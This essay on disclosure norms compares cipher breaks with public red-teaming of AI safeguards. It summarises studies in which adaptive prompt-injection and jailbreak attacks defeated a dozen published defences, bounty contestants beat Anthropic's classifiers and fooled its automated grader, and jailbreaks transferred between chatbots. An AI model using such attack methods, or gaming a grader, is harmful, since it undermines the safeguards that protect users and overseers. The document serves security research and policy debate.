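Mifare Classic is a contactless smart card released in 1994. London's Oyster card and the Dutch public transport card used it, as did companies' building entry systems. Its manufacturer, NXP, kept the cipher secret. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had worked out much of it by photographing the layers of the chip through a microscope. The following year a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands reconstructed the whole system. The team could recover the secret key in less than a second on ordinary hardware, using data from one or two attempts to log in to a genuine card reader, and then clone cards. The key was only 48 bits long, and flaws in the cipher let attackers find it without trying every possible key. NXP sued to stop publication and lost. Its replacement card, Mifare Plus, used AES.

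TETRA, a radio standard from 1995, carries the communications of police forces, emergency services and infrastructure operators in many countries. The European standards body ETSI disclosed its ciphers only to organisations that signed confidentiality agreements. Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and published their findings in July 2023. One cipher, TEA1, nominally had an 80-bit key but secretly reduced it to 32 bits, or about four billion possibilities, which a laptop can search in about a minute. Midnight Blue called this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. It later agreed to publish the ciphers. In August 2025 the same researchers reported that one version of TETRA's additional end-to-end encryption, whose design was also secret, used AES, a sound public cipher, but cut the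 effective key from 128 bits to 56.

These examples don't show that secret designs are always worse, because journalists and researchers report the ones that fail, and a secret cipher that withstands examination attracts much less attention. Public designs fail too, but cryptographers found the flaws in Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK before NIST had standardised any of them. Mifare Classic had been on sale for 13 years when outsiders examined it closely, and TETRA had been in use for more than two decades. Replacing them meant changing cards, readers and radios, while NIST only had to mark HAWK as withdrawn on its website. An open competition would almost certainly have exposed TEA1's shortened key within weeks, because anyone who read the specification could have seen it.

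### Attacks on published AI defences

AI researchers publish defences too, but they have often tested them much less severely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences. The team included people from three commercial rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, to make the model act against that user.

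The designers had typically tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general attack program not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated methods all follow a similar loop of proposing wordings, scoring how well each works, and using the best to produce better ones. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

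The 12 defences took four approaches, all of which failed. Some defences added instructions telling the model to focus on the user's real request. Two of these had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. Other defences trained the model on known attacks. The attack success rate against one of these rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and against another it reached 100%. A third group placed a separate filter around the model. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

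The last group of defences relied on information hidden from the attacker, which makes it a small test of Kerckhoffs's principle. One of them, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request, and flags an attack if the model still tries to take the same actions. Keeping the method secret helped somewhat, but attackers who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew all the details.

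These percentages come from different tests, so they don't rank the defences, and the attacks on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which the public normally can't see. Nasr and colleagues also gave themselves ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. A defence that takes a lot of computing to beat may still deter casual troublemakers, and they agree that filters are useful for that. But the study shows that the original near-zero figures were almost worthless as evidence of how the defences would hold up against a determined opponent. People were also still better than programs at beating the defences. In one set of comparisons, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants between them succeeded in all of them.

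### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic has come closer than most developers to inviting public attack the way cryptographers do. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test, which used an early version of the filters. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part over two months. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. The questions were chosen so that the answers would not themselves be hazardous. An automated grader compared each answer with an unprotected model's answer and counted it if it had at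 least half as much detail. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report.

No one succeeded in an estimated 4,700 hours of attempts, which is between two and three years of full-time work for one person. But the filters were too strict to deploy, because they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. The attackers also targeted the grader more than the filters. Some submitted answers that scored well because they were very long, and others rewrote the question until it was nearly innocent. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited an error in how Anthropic had installed the filters, which let a little text through after the filters had been triggered.

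The second test was open to anyone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system over a week in February 2025. They had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one succeeded in the first five days, but then four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak, another to be borderline, and the other two not to qualify. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

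The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated persistent attackers and closed the gaps they found.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested later versions in a similar way. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions.

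| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the main test | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system costs far less to run than the others, and its low refusal rate is a real improvement on 44%. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. If it had the same rate of flaws as the version before it, 198,000 attempts would find between one and two flaws on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, attackers would find at most one about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme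 found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. An empty cell in the table may only mean that the best attackers were working outside the programme.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Designers of cryptographic schemes make exact claims. The HAWK team said that finding a HAWK-512 key would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, so an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁸ would refute the claim, and a computer can check a recovered key by signing a message with it. Claims about AI safeguards are much looser. Anthropic had to decide whether each of four successful attacks was universal, and its results depend on how much detail counts as harmful. A jailbreak can also damage the model's abilities. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A bad actor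 who gets past the filter may therefore get unreliable help, which a count of successful attacks doesn't capture.

Evidence also accumulates better for ciphers than for AI safeguards. AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then counts in its favour. Developers replace models and filters every few months, which gets repairs to users quickly but means that evidence has to be gathered again. Part of Anthropic's final system, for example, uses the internal signals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so developers have to retrain that part for the next model, and nobody knows how much of the old evidence still applies.

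A cipher designer can usually add a safety margin with little downside, for example by adding rounds. When safeguard designers add one, the model refuses more requests from honest users, as the 44% figure shows. Developers also cannot easily wait for a contest to finish. HAWK had no users to protect, but people attack a chatbot's safeguards from the day it launches, and withdrawing a broken filter would leave the model less protected than before.

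The biggest difference between ciphers and AI defences may be that some ciphers survive public attack. NIST ended the AES competition with five designs that nobody had broken, so it could choose the most convenient. None of the 12 defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* survived. A contest among them would have had no winner, though it could still have shown which took the most work to beat.

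### What a fair contest would need

That suggests a more modest contest, which would measure the resources needed to defeat a safeguard. Entrants would commit in advance to a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as that a skilled team with a fixed budget will not get useful answers to more than a certain share of the questions. The organisers would also have to limit how much a safeguard may cost to run and how many harmless requests it may refuse, because otherwise the strictest filter would win by refusing almost everyone.

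Attackers should know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about every defence in the system, and ask researchers to release code and make their defences easy to try. Anthropic described its system's architecture to participants in its first test, but Sharma and colleagues left some details out of the paper to protect the system. To avoid that conflict, an organiser could give attackers the full details of a separate copy that no customer uses and that blocks harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions. Deliberately weakened copies would also help. HAWK-256 let attackers show that their method worked on a target they could break, and a filter with a looser threshold might do the same.

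Grading would need more care than it does in cryptography. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders can be fooled, and Anthropic's contestants exploited that weakness. In the public test, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one of the questions. Human experts would have to check the successful attacks, and they should not work for the company whose safeguard is being tested. Anthropic wrote the rules for its own tests and decided who had won. It reported the failures candidly, but NIST was a more convincing judge because it had no cipher of its own in the competition.

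The contest would also have to attract good attackers and keep them interested. In December 2025, well into the second round of its signature contest, NIST was still encouraging people to attack the candidates (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Cryptographers respond to such invitations because a successful attack makes a good paper. A safeguard contest could also offer money, but contestants would need to know in advance what they could publish and whom they had to tell first. AI companies could enter their own safeguards and attack each other's, as the AES teams did with their ciphers. Each round might last a few months and use the same questions and attack budget, so that organisers could compare safeguards from year to year even after developers had replaced the underlying models.

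## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

The attacks on Rainbow and HAWK put almost nobody in danger, because both schemes were still candidates. Publication is a harder choice once people depend on a system. A paper that shows the owners what to repair also shows attackers what to exploit. Researchers who publish anyway usually rely on four premises:

1. Attackers would find the weakness anyway.
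2. Defenders learn more from publication than attackers do.
3. A fix exists.
4. The fix reaches the people at risk in time.

The premises don't all matter in every case. If attackers already know a weakness, publishing it does little harm, and users can at least stop relying on the system even if nobody can fix it. If attackers don't know the weakness and are unlikely to find it, the case for publishing depends almost entirely on whether defenders can fix it.

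### Where secrecy works

Security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while an American slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. In a 2004 article, the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. He sorted disclosures by how much they tell attackers and how much they help defenders (summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*).

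| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Tells attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Tells attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A cipher's specification belongs in the open source category, because attackers will probably get hold of it anyway and other cryptographers may find its faults. The position of a land mine belongs in the military category, because the army that laid it has little to learn from outsiders. Many newly discovered software flaws start in the information sharing category. Attackers and defenders would both learn a lot from them, so whoever holds the information would like to tell only the defenders. In the public domain category, everyone already has the information, so repeating it changes little.

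Swire concluded that secrecy suits an army because it knows who its own people are and can order them to act. Disclosure does more good when the defenders are many strangers whom nobody can contact privately or force to install a fix.

Computer security tends towards openness because attackers can try again. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but his friends will walk around it next time, unless the defender digs new pits between attacks. But a trespasser can pass a hidden camera many times without learning where it is. Attackers can easily probe firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers over and over, so a hidden trap in any of them soon stops working.

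Attackers can learn how a chatbot's filters work by testing them repeatedly, so secrecy protects the filters less over time. They learn less about a system that quietly looks for suspicious accounts, so its developer has a better reason to keep the details secret.

Swire's approach requires someone to estimate how much attackers will learn. The security specialist Adam Shostack thought this was harder than Swire allowed. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), he warned that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire had also suggested that supporters of openness assume attackers already know everything relevant, much as some economists assume that share prices reflect all public and private information. Shostack questioned this comparison, answering that attackers need only enough information to succeed,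 and that it is hard to know how well the underground market supplies it. Swire replied that, if this was right, there was less reason to withhold information from the public.

### How often someone else finds the same weakness

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software that supported up to two-thirds of web traffic in 2014. It was in the code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. Two studies published in 2017 found that rediscovery is much less common than cases like this suggest.

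*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for RAND, examined more than 200 flaws for which someone had written an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group nicknamed BUSBY, which *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues) describes as a proxy for a nation state. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the figure was under 1% over 90 days, and that 40% of the flaws became public at some point between 2002 and 2016.

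The study also found an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rate of 5.7% a year. At that rate the average flaw would last about 17 years, while a life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 14%. A quarter of the exploits survived no more than 18 months. When Ablon presented the results, she pointed out that the choice of time interval can change the measured rate considerably, so 5.7% is better treated as a low estimate than as a constant. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, one seller of exploits said the average life was closer to one year in his experience, with a maximum of three.

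The other study used developers' own records. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties reported it before it became public, which usually happened when the fix came out. They looked almost entirely at high- or critical-severity flaws, but included medium-severity ones for OpenSSL.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Share |
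|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures are from an October 2017 revision. The original July version counted some duplicates that Google's automated testing system had generated by itself. The revision still counts flaws that both that system and an outsider found, which is reasonable because they are separate parties.

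Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two studies to differences in data and method. BUSBY's researchers found flaws that could support working exploits and kept them private. Chrome and Android attract many people looking for rewards, who often use similar tools and are likely to find the same easier flaws. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, saw duplicates for 16.9% of the most serious flaws but 28.1% of those one severity level down.

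The studies also counted different events. RAND's researchers saw a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. Their data would not show that a foreign intelligence agency had found the same flaw and kept quiet, which is the case that most worries critics of government stockpiles. Herr and colleagues saw duplicate reports to a developer, but only until the fix came out, because few people report a flaw after that. One person connected with OpenSSL told them that this window could be as short as seven days. Other rediscoveries are missing because records are incomplete. For example, OpenSSL's list credits only one of Heartbleed's two finders.

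Neither study therefore measured the chance that an enemy will find a particular flaw, and both probably underestimate it. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence from flaws that had been kept secret. When a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, the leak included five serious flaws, one of which others had already found and patched. That is 20%, but five is a small sample, and nobody outside the agency knows how representative those flaws were.

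The rates are still evidence against the strong form of the premise, because most serious flaws in these studies had only one known finder. An attacker looking for a way into a system will often find one, but it will usually not be the flaw the researcher was considering publishing.

Researchers sometimes reason that their paper makes no difference because another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this consideration because every team could use it to excuse itself. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

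### What each side learns

Publication has a clear advantage for defenders because it reaches people the finder could never list. An administrator can switch off a vulnerable feature before the fix arrives, and designers of other products can check for the same mistake. Schneier defended full disclosure more generally in eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, calling it "the worst we can do, except for everything else". He thought people confuse information about a weakness with the weakness itself, and that nothing improves when everyone keeps quiet.

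Attackers read the same publications, though. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the target population and were more likely to start soon after the report. This is direct evidence that publication can tell attackers something new. It doesn't settle which side gains more overall, because counting attacks leaves out the harm that defenders avoided by repairing the system or designing the next one better.

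The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, in theory, openness should help attackers and defenders equally. His model comes from the study of software reliability. Testers examine a large program, and developers remove each fault they find. The obvious faults go first, so progress slows. After t hours of testing, the chance of a failure in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the program about ten times as reliable.

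Suppose that hiding the source code makes every fault five times harder to find. In 10,000 hours, testers then do only as much useful work as they would in 2,000 hours with the code, so the program they leave would fail five times as often as an open one under the same scrutiny. But the attacker also lacks the code, so he takes five times as long to find a fault. The two effects cancel, and he is just as likely to succeed in the next hour as he would be against an open program.

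Anderson thought a company with a large commercial product would usually gain little by showing the code only to its own testers. The few dozen employees with access to the code may be far more efficient, but tens of thousands of outside testers without access soon do most of the testing.

The result holds only if the program has many independent faults, people find them at random, and developers fix each one immediately. Anderson wanted to draw attention to cases where these conditions fail. One is a program with a very large number of rare faults, such as a million faults that would each take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works a million hours will remove about a thousand, so there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that he has removed the one the attacker found.

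In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla argues that if flaws are numerous and unrelated, fixing one barely protects the people who install the fix, while publishing the flaw makes everyone else easy to attack. RAND's low rediscovery rate is consistent with this, because two searchers would seldom find the same flaw if there were very many. The low rate may also mean that flaws are hard to find.

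When a system has related faults, publishing one can lead people to the others. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs for some 20 years with special processors that few people outside the payments industry had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and according to Anderson the technology became largely ineffective. Publication helped attackers in the short run, but the banks also learned that they had been relying on a design nobody had properly tested.

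Rescorla's objection doesn't apply to ciphers because they are small. A cipher's specification may be only a few pages long and have no serious flaws, so cryptographers can study all of it and learn something from each failed attack. A chatbot's safeguards look more like the program with a million faults, since there are countless ways to word a request. Publishing a single jailbreak may therefore do little for security unless the developer can use it to block many similar ones.

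### Whether a fix exists and arrives in time

Developers often fix a flaw faster when others know about it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which used records from two public databases, found that disclosure raised the probability of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Anderson's team often saw vendors keep quiet about faults until television coverage forced them to act. The team once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing, and the vendor spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame.

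Publishing a flaw can't force a fix if none exists. In 2003 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Such papers were normal in computer security, his field, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show why the two professions disagreed. Blaze wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Fixing the flaw would have meant changing locks by hand in offices, hotels and apartment blocks around the world. Some biological findings are worse, because no amount of money would buy a quick fix.

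Even when a fix exists, it may not reach the people who need it. Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in its SQL Server database software in July 2002. eWeek's *When to Shed Light* (2003) recounts that six months later a worm called Slammer used the flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched machines in less than 15 minutes. Anderson wrote soon afterwards that most network attacks used flaws that already had patches. Customers often had good reason to wait, since a patch can break an important system.

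Delivery of fixes has improved since then. A company that runs a website can repair it for every visitor at once, and many programs now update themselves. But the skilled developers in RAND's data took a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so an organisation that installs updates once a month may install the fix after an exploit already exists.

### Why openness helps less in AI

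Shevlane and Dafoe built these considerations into a checklist for scientific research in general. Publication does little additional harm if attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. It also does little harm if attackers can't use the knowledge, which depends on whether they read and understand research, how much extra equipment and expertise they need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge to offensive use. For example, a published description of a detector may help someone evade it.

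Publication most helps people of moderate ability. The most capable attackers could have made the discovery themselves, and the least capable can't apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between a "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what the researcher releases. An original insight mainly helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Ready-made code extends the zone to people with little skill, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training.

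As with attackers, publishing a warning adds little if defenders already know about the danger or would easily have discovered it. Otherwise, its value depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it is to spread. A superficial fault is easier to correct than one in the foundations of a system. A solution is easier to spread if one organisation can make the change for everybody than if each user has to act.

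Software flaws do well on this checklist. New ones appear constantly, so attackers can often find their own. Developers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Nuclear engineering does badly because, if both sides had learned how to enrich uranium in the 1960s, each could have built bombs, but a centrifuge design would not have helped either build a better shelter.

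Shevlane and Dafoe place AI research between the two, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. A general warning to distrust voices would burden everyone and might make people doubt genuine calls.

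Software that detects AI output could help defenders, but it has limits. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake-news generator Grover, found that articles that had slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of the new ones. Someone with a copy of the detector could use it to select such articles. A company trying to catch fake voices might also have to monitor every call and tolerate false alarms.

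Large technology companies are often the main defenders, and they already employ many AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these companies would likely make a relevant discovery on their own, so publishing it would help them less. Some governments may also be able to make the discovery themselves, but many less capable wrongdoers can't. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security, and accepted that scientific and economic benefits might still justify publishing.

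Their argument is strongest for the kinds of misuse people had in mind in 2020, such as impersonation and mass-produced text. It applies less well to a jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can try to block it centrally without asking users to do anything. A flaw that a model finds in a web browser is an ordinary software flaw, so the older argument for disclosure applies. A single rule for all AI findings therefore makes little sense, because whether to publish depends mostly on what would have to be repaired.

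### How AI changes the rate of rediscovery

The 2017 studies describe a period when finding a serious flaw usually took scarce human skill. AI models make the search cheaper, so more people can do it, and many of them use the same few models. People who search in similar ways tend to find similar flaws. Herr and colleagues noted that when a testing tool is widely available, malicious people are more likely to be using it too. The same is probably true of a model that anyone can rent. In 2026, two laboratories separately found cryptographic weaknesses.

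The effect may not last. If developers run the best models on their own code first and fix what they find, the remaining flaws will be those the models tend to miss. The rediscovery rate also depends on how many flaws there are. In Anderson's program with a million faults, ten times as many searchers would still seldom find the same one. Rediscovery should therefore rise most where a system has only a few serious weaknesses and many people want to find them. A popular cipher fits that description better than a large, untidy program.

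AI also affects what attackers can do with a publication. Six years ago, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique had to set up a laboratory and work through the failures, which gave defenders time to react. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* argues that a mediocre model and some patience can now replace much of that experience. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone is moving down because more people can apply what they read. The upper edge is moving down too, because more people could have made the discovery themselves with a model's help. Publication becomes more dangerous if the lower edge moves faster, and matters less if the upper edge does.

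A researcher could estimate how soon attackers will find the weakness by giving the same system to several publicly available models and counting how often they find it without a hint. If they find it in half the attempts, he should assume that attackers will have it soon. If they never find it, a longer delay before publishing is easier to justify, though a better model may arrive in the meantime.

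### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation illustrates how the premises interact. Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in a system that people will use for another T years. We can measure the harm as the number of those years in which attackers know about the weakness and nobody has fixed it. If the researcher publishes at once, the harm is F, the number of years it takes to fix the weakness, or T if no fix exists.

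If the researcher keeps silent, attackers may still discover the weakness. Let r be the rediscovery rate per year. The chance that they have found it by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole period gives an expected harm of

T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

If the researcher tells only the developer, the same formula applies with F in place of T, because the fix ends the danger. The table assumes the system stays in use for five years. The annual rates of discovery by attackers are RAND's 5.7%, the roughly 14.5% implied by RAND's estimate of a 6.9-year life expectancy, and a rate of 1, at which attackers take a year on average to find the weakness.

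| Choice | r = 0.057 | r = 0.145 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, three-month fix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tell the developer privately, three-month fix | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Keep silent for five years | 0.65 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Publish at once, no fix possible | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A rate of 1 is high but not absurd. In Herr and colleagues' data, other people reported 6.9% of Chrome's flaws again within a month. If that had continued all year, the rate would have been about 0.86. The rate fell quickly instead, probably because people rediscovered the easiest flaws early and because the count for each flaw stopped once it was fixed.

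When a fix is possible, private notice is the best choice at every rate in the table, and at RAND's rate it leaves an expected exposure of less than a day. Five years of silence is worse than immediate publication once r exceeds about 0.02, just over a third of RAND's rate. A low rediscovery rate is therefore a good reason to give a developer a few months to fix a flaw, but not to keep it secret for years.

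Without a fix, private notice achieves nothing by itself, and silence always does better than publication in this model. Silence prevents more than four of the five years of exposure at a rate of 0.057, but only one at a rate of 1.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse some of these results. If one user in ten never installs the fix, the average exposure from immediate publication rises from 0.25 to about 0.73 years, which is worse than silence at RAND's rate. Exposure under private notice rises to about 0.48 years, because the patch helps attackers find the flaw, but private notice is still the best option. Developers may also work more slowly without publicity. If the private fix took two and a half times as long, the exposure would be only about 0.01 years at RAND's rate and 0.16 at a rate of 1. If the developer never finished, private notice would amount to silence, a danger that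 a fixed publication date guards against.

The calculation also assumes that no attacker knew of the weakness at the start. If there is a one-in-ten chance that one did, the expected harm of silence at RAND's rate rises from 0.65 to about 1.1 years. The calculation also leaves out what publication teaches the designers of later systems, which is much of the reason cryptographers publish attacks on schemes nobody uses.

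Its crudest simplification is to count every year of exposure equally. Someone who rediscovers a weakness may keep it to himself, while publication offers it to everyone, so a year of public knowledge will often do more damage than a year of private knowledge. But users can take precautions against a weakness they know about. The damage also depends on how much skill the attack requires. An attack that needs a specialist laboratory may be public for a year without anyone carrying it out, but within minutes people can start using one that only requires copying a sentence into a chatbot.

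## Reporting jailbreaks: who is told, and when

Most security researchers who find a flaw in working software now tell its maker first and the public later. They reached that compromise after years of argument, and the deadlines are still changing.

### How the two kinds of disclosure arose

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a noticeable share of the computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that took reports of flaws and passed them to vendors. CERT/CC kept the details private, and some vendors took years to produce a fix. In 1993 people tired of waiting started a mailing list called Bugtraq. Its members practised full disclosure and often posted working attack code.

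Posts on Bugtraq embarrassed vendors into acting, but attackers could read them too. After a series of damaging worms in 2001, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, accused researchers who published attack code of "information anarchy". A few months later, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal drafted an internet standard under which whoever found a flaw would tell the vendor, allow time for a fix and then publish. People called this "responsible disclosure" until 2010, when Microsoft began promoting the less judgmental name "coordinated disclosure". Hall and colleagues describe both the private report and the later publication as accepted practice.

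### A deadline for the vendor

A vendor that controls when a flaw is published can delay indefinitely. For over a decade before Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from any company, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team therefore includes a publication date with each report it sends to a vendor.

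The researcher first sends a technical description to the vendor responsible for the fix. The vendor reproduces the fault and decides whether it is a security problem. If the vendor declines to fix it, Project Zero publishes immediately, reasoning that an ordinary bug needs no secrecy. This gives vendors a reason to assess reports carefully. If the vendor agrees to fix it, the embargo continues while the vendor writes and tests a patch, sometimes with the researcher's help. On the disclosure date, Project Zero publishes the report, usually with code that demonstrates the flaw. By July 2025, vendors had fixed all but 95 of 2,131 flaws before the details came out.

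Project Zero changed its rules in November 2026. Until then, a vendor that met the 90-day deadline got another 30 days for users to install the patch before the team published the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that this allowance no longer made sense because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team now publishes the details on day 90 regardless of when the vendor releases the patch. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, the team used to publish on day 77, so users now have 13 more days to update. A vendor that patches on day 90 no longer gets the extra 30 days. The seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using remains.

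Anthropic, which reports flaws that its models find in other people's software, is shortening its deadlines too.

| Who reports the flaw | Deadline in November 2026 | Planned deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |

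Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as a main reason for the change. A 90-day embargo made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but the company no longer expects flaws to stay private that long. It will still negotiate a disclosure date for some flaws, including those that can only be fixed by changing a technical specification, which is true of many cryptographic breaks.

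### The SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. People who sign a file digitally sign its fingerprint instead of the whole file. If two files have the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. A forger with two such contracts could get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other.

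Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ computations. In February 2017, Marc Stevens and colleagues from the Dutch research institute CWI and from Google reported in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* that they had found one with about 2⁶³, roughly 100,000 times fewer. The search still took the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single processor and 110 years on a single graphics chip.

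Nobody could patch SHA-1, because a changed hash function is a different function, and every system using the old one has to switch. The researchers published their paper at once, along with two PDF files that had different contents but the same SHA-1 hash, and a tool for detecting files made with the attack. They said they would wait 90 days, following Google's disclosure policy, before releasing code for making such pairs.

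Delaying the code's release hid less than it seemed to. SHA-1 processes a file block by block, so once two files have collided, their fingerprints still match if the same data is added to the end of both. Within days, other people had used the beginnings of the two published files to make new colliding pairs, without the withheld code or the enormous computation. A developer also added the two files to the code repository of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, as part of a test. The repository's software, which relied on SHA-1 fingerprints, stopped working properly.

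This did little damage, because the most important users had already moved away from SHA-1. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had published a theoretical attack on it in 2005. NIST told US agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2013, and the companies that issue certificates for public websites stopped using it at the start of 2016 in favor of SHA-256, a newer function with a longer fingerprint. Chrome rejected the remaining SHA-1 certificates from January 2017, and Firefox did so in the week of the announcement. Other systems have been slower, and NIST does not plan to finish retiring SHA-1 until the end of 2030.

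Users of SHA-1 had 12 years of public warning while the attack was too expensive to carry out. Browser makers set the deadline for replacing it. Developers of AI models seldom get such warning, because a jailbreak usually works from the day someone finds it.

### Which developers to tell

Someone who finds a jailbreak often has more than one vendor to tell. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on open-weight models also worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They told those companies and Meta before publishing. They then released their code, arguing that any dedicated team could have discovered the technique.

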